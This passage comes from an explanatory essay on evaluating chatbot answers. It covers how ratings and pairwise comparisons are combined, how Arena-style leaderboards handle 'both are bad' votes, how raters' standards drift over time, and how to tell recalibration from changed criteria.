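Suppose raters give a January answer 50 out of 100 and a March answer 60, and 75% of them prefer the March answer. Ignoring noise, the two answers are one unit apart, so ten rating points equal one unit and a is 0.1. If the developer sets the January answer's quality at 0, b is −5. An answer with a rating of 70 then has a quality of 2, even if nobody has compared it with another answer.

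Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that the straight line fitted their data well. Ratings were 50% noisier than comparisons for compressed videos and 24% noisier for one large set of distorted images, but 20% less noisy for another. When they reanalyzed four of Shah and colleagues' experiments, they found that ratings were noisier for the pitch of piano notes but less noisy for city distances, ages and spelling mistakes. Neither format was more precise on every task, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues recommend a pilot study to estimate c.

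On the large image set for which ratings were 24% noisier, people took 7.7 seconds per rating and 3.4 seconds per comparison. In simulations with these figures, comparisons did better than ratings for the same total time. This advantage may not hold for long chatbot answers.

Adding ratings barely changed the scores for that image set, perhaps because there were far more comparisons than ratings. Ratings were more useful for linking groups of items that nobody had compared with each other. In another simulation, the comparisons left the items in two unconnected groups, and a fifth of the ratings were missing. With 30 simulated observers, the combined method's typical error was 0.126 units, compared with 0.116 for comparisons without such a gap, which took almost the same time. Linking groups through ratings could help a developer place answers to different prompts on one scale, since raters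 can't easily choose between advice about a parking fine and advice about chest pain.

But the links are only as stable as the ratings. The method uses the same a and b for a whole dataset, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues didn't test whether those values change over time. Suppose the raters in the example become stricter by June and give every answer 10 points less. A June answer as good as the March one then gets 50 instead of 60. If only ratings connect the two months, the method places the June answer one unit too low.

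The developer could estimate a separate a and b for each month. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did this for two image sets with different rating scales, and linked the sets by collecting 946 comparisons of images across them. Likewise, some raters would have to compare June answers with January answers, or rate stored January answers again in June, because the original ratings alone aren't enough to correct for a change in standards.

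The scale also needs a zero. In image research, the zero can be the undistorted original, so an image's score shows how much damage people see. A chatbot's answer has no perfect original, so the developer still has to decide what counts as good enough.

### Asking whether either output is acceptable

Raters can make an absolute judgment as part of a comparison. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons because setting a consistent grading standard for so many users was difficult. But they also let voters call a tie or press the "both are bad" button, which requires an absolute judgment.

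The site, now called Arena, appears to discard that judgment when it ranks models. Arena's *FAQ* says votes feed a Bradley–Terry model but doesn't mention "both are bad". *RSI Arena* (2026), which calculates ratings the same way as Arena's leaderboard, counts a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, as Chen and colleagues do.

This lets a moving threshold affect the ranking scores. Suppose that voters who pick a winner always prefer model A to model B by 3 to 1, but more and more voters reject both. On the scale in the last column, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1:

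| Votes for A | Votes for B | "Both are bad" | A's share, counting half-wins | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% | 191 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 70% | 147 |
| 45 | 15 | 40 | 65% | 108 |

A's lead shrinks by almost half, even though no rater thinks less of A relative to B. Something similar may have happened on Arena. Chen and colleagues found that, for the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose as the share of votes that picked a winner fell, while the share of ordinary ties hardly changed.

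Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found in simulations that splitting ties into half-wins makes differences look too small. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the practice on real votes in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. When they stopped updating models' ratings after draws, predictions of later votes became 0.5% to 3% more accurate on average, depending on the rating system. Draws were more common on very easy questions but had little to do with how close the two models' ratings were. Tang and colleagues didn't analyze "both are bad" votes separately, and an easy question explains two good answers better than two bad ones.

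Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of Arena's data, scores a "both are bad" vote as 0, the same as a loss. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) instead uses the vote to estimate each model's absolute quality as well as its rank, much as Rho and Lee's method does. Its statistical model includes an imaginary bad model with a score of zero, and "both are bad" becomes more likely when both real models have low scores.

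A voter who presses "both are bad" still doesn't record which answer was less bad, and one who picks a winner doesn't record whether the loser was acceptable. Chen and colleagues suggest requiring every voter to pick the better answer and judge acceptability separately. If the public became stricter, the acceptability judgments would change, but voters would still pick a winner every time.

Survey researchers use a similar method called anchored best–worst scaling. In ordinary best–worst scaling, people see several items and pick the best and the worst, which gives only relative results. If someone shown A, B, C and D picks A as best and D as worst, those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only B against C.

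In one anchored version, raters also say whether all, some or none of the items are good enough. The researcher treats the threshold for "good enough" as an extra item with a score of zero. The threshold ranks above every item if the answer is "none", and between the best and worst items if the answer is "some". Each item's final score shows how far it is above or below the threshold. A developer could do the same with four chatbot answers to one prompt, though reading four long answers might tire raters.

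### Keeping "acceptable" fixed

"Acceptable" is itself a threshold that can move. The clearest evidence is the rise in "both are bad" votes on unchanged models. Hiring new raters wouldn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues looked only at each voter's first recorded vote and found that people who arrived later were harsher on the same pair of models, by 1.25 percentage points per month. These newcomers may have been different kinds of people, but they may also have used better chatbots before voting.

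One remedy is to measure the drift on reference outputs and subtract it. If the share of "both are bad" votes rises by 5 points on pairs of unchanged models but only by 2 points on pairs with a developer's new version, the new version has improved by about 3 points relative to the unchanged models. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 unchanged models. For each one, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that drift from its results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19.

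This correction removes any effect that all the models share, including the effect of harder prompts. Chen and colleagues note that reusing the same prompts and answers would give a stricter reference, because the task would also stay the same.

Defenders of acceptability judgments can also tie them to facts. A developer can ask whether advice about a parking fine gives the correct deadline and whether the user could send the draft letter unchanged, rather than whether the advice is acceptable. For a coding assistant, the developer could ask whether the program passes its tests. Raters who become harder to please should still give the same answers to such questions.

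Factual checks differ in how well they protect against shifting standards. A program can run a test identically in January and June, but a person counting errors may start to notice more of them, or to count ones that used to seem trivial. Factual checks also cover only what the developer thought to ask about. An answer that gives the right deadline can still be condescending, and a list of requirements from January may leave out something that users have come to need by June. Chen and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting a measure with a fixed standard alongside one that reflects current satisfaction.

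### Telling recalibration from reweighting

A developer can use stored outputs, ratings and comparisons together to find out how raters have changed. For example, raters score every answer in a batch in January and compare pairs of the answers. In June, the developer gives the same raters the whole batch again, unchanged to avoid a context effect. The raters judge it as part of their ordinary work, and the developer doesn't tell them that the answers are old.

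If the ratings fall but the comparisons stay the same apart from noise, the raters have probably recalibrated. If the comparisons reverse more often than chance would explain, the raters have probably reweighted their criteria, and the ratings may have changed for the same reason.

To estimate how many reversals to expect by chance, the developer can repeat the comparisons after a week, when raters' values should hardly have changed. Suppose raters make the same choice on 80% of 200 pairs after a week. If they repeat 78% of their January choices in June, the difference could easily be chance. If they repeat only 65%, something has changed, though they may have become less careful rather than changed their values.

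The direction of the reversals helps to distinguish carelessness from a change in what raters value. Suppose each pair contains a more accurate answer and a better-written one, and 70 of the 200 choices reverse. Carelessness should produce about 35 reversals each way. If 50 of the 70 favour the more accurate answer, the raters probably care more about accuracy than they did in January.

Stable ratings are harder to interpret, because raters could return to their old scores when they see the old batch again, as in the speech experiments, even if they have become stricter in their everyday work. The developer can check this by also mixing some of the old answers into a current batch. Suppose those answers averaged 4.0 in January and now average 3.7 in the old batch and 3.1 among June answers. The 0.3 drop in the unchanged batch suggests recalibration, and the further 0.6 drop among June answers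 is a context effect.

Closer reading could still be mistaken for recalibration. Chen and colleagues propose using answers with known flaws to tell them apart. A developer could plant errors in some of the stored answers and ask raters to mark any they find. If raters find more of the errors in June, they are reading more closely. If they find the same errors but give lower scores, they have raised their thresholds.
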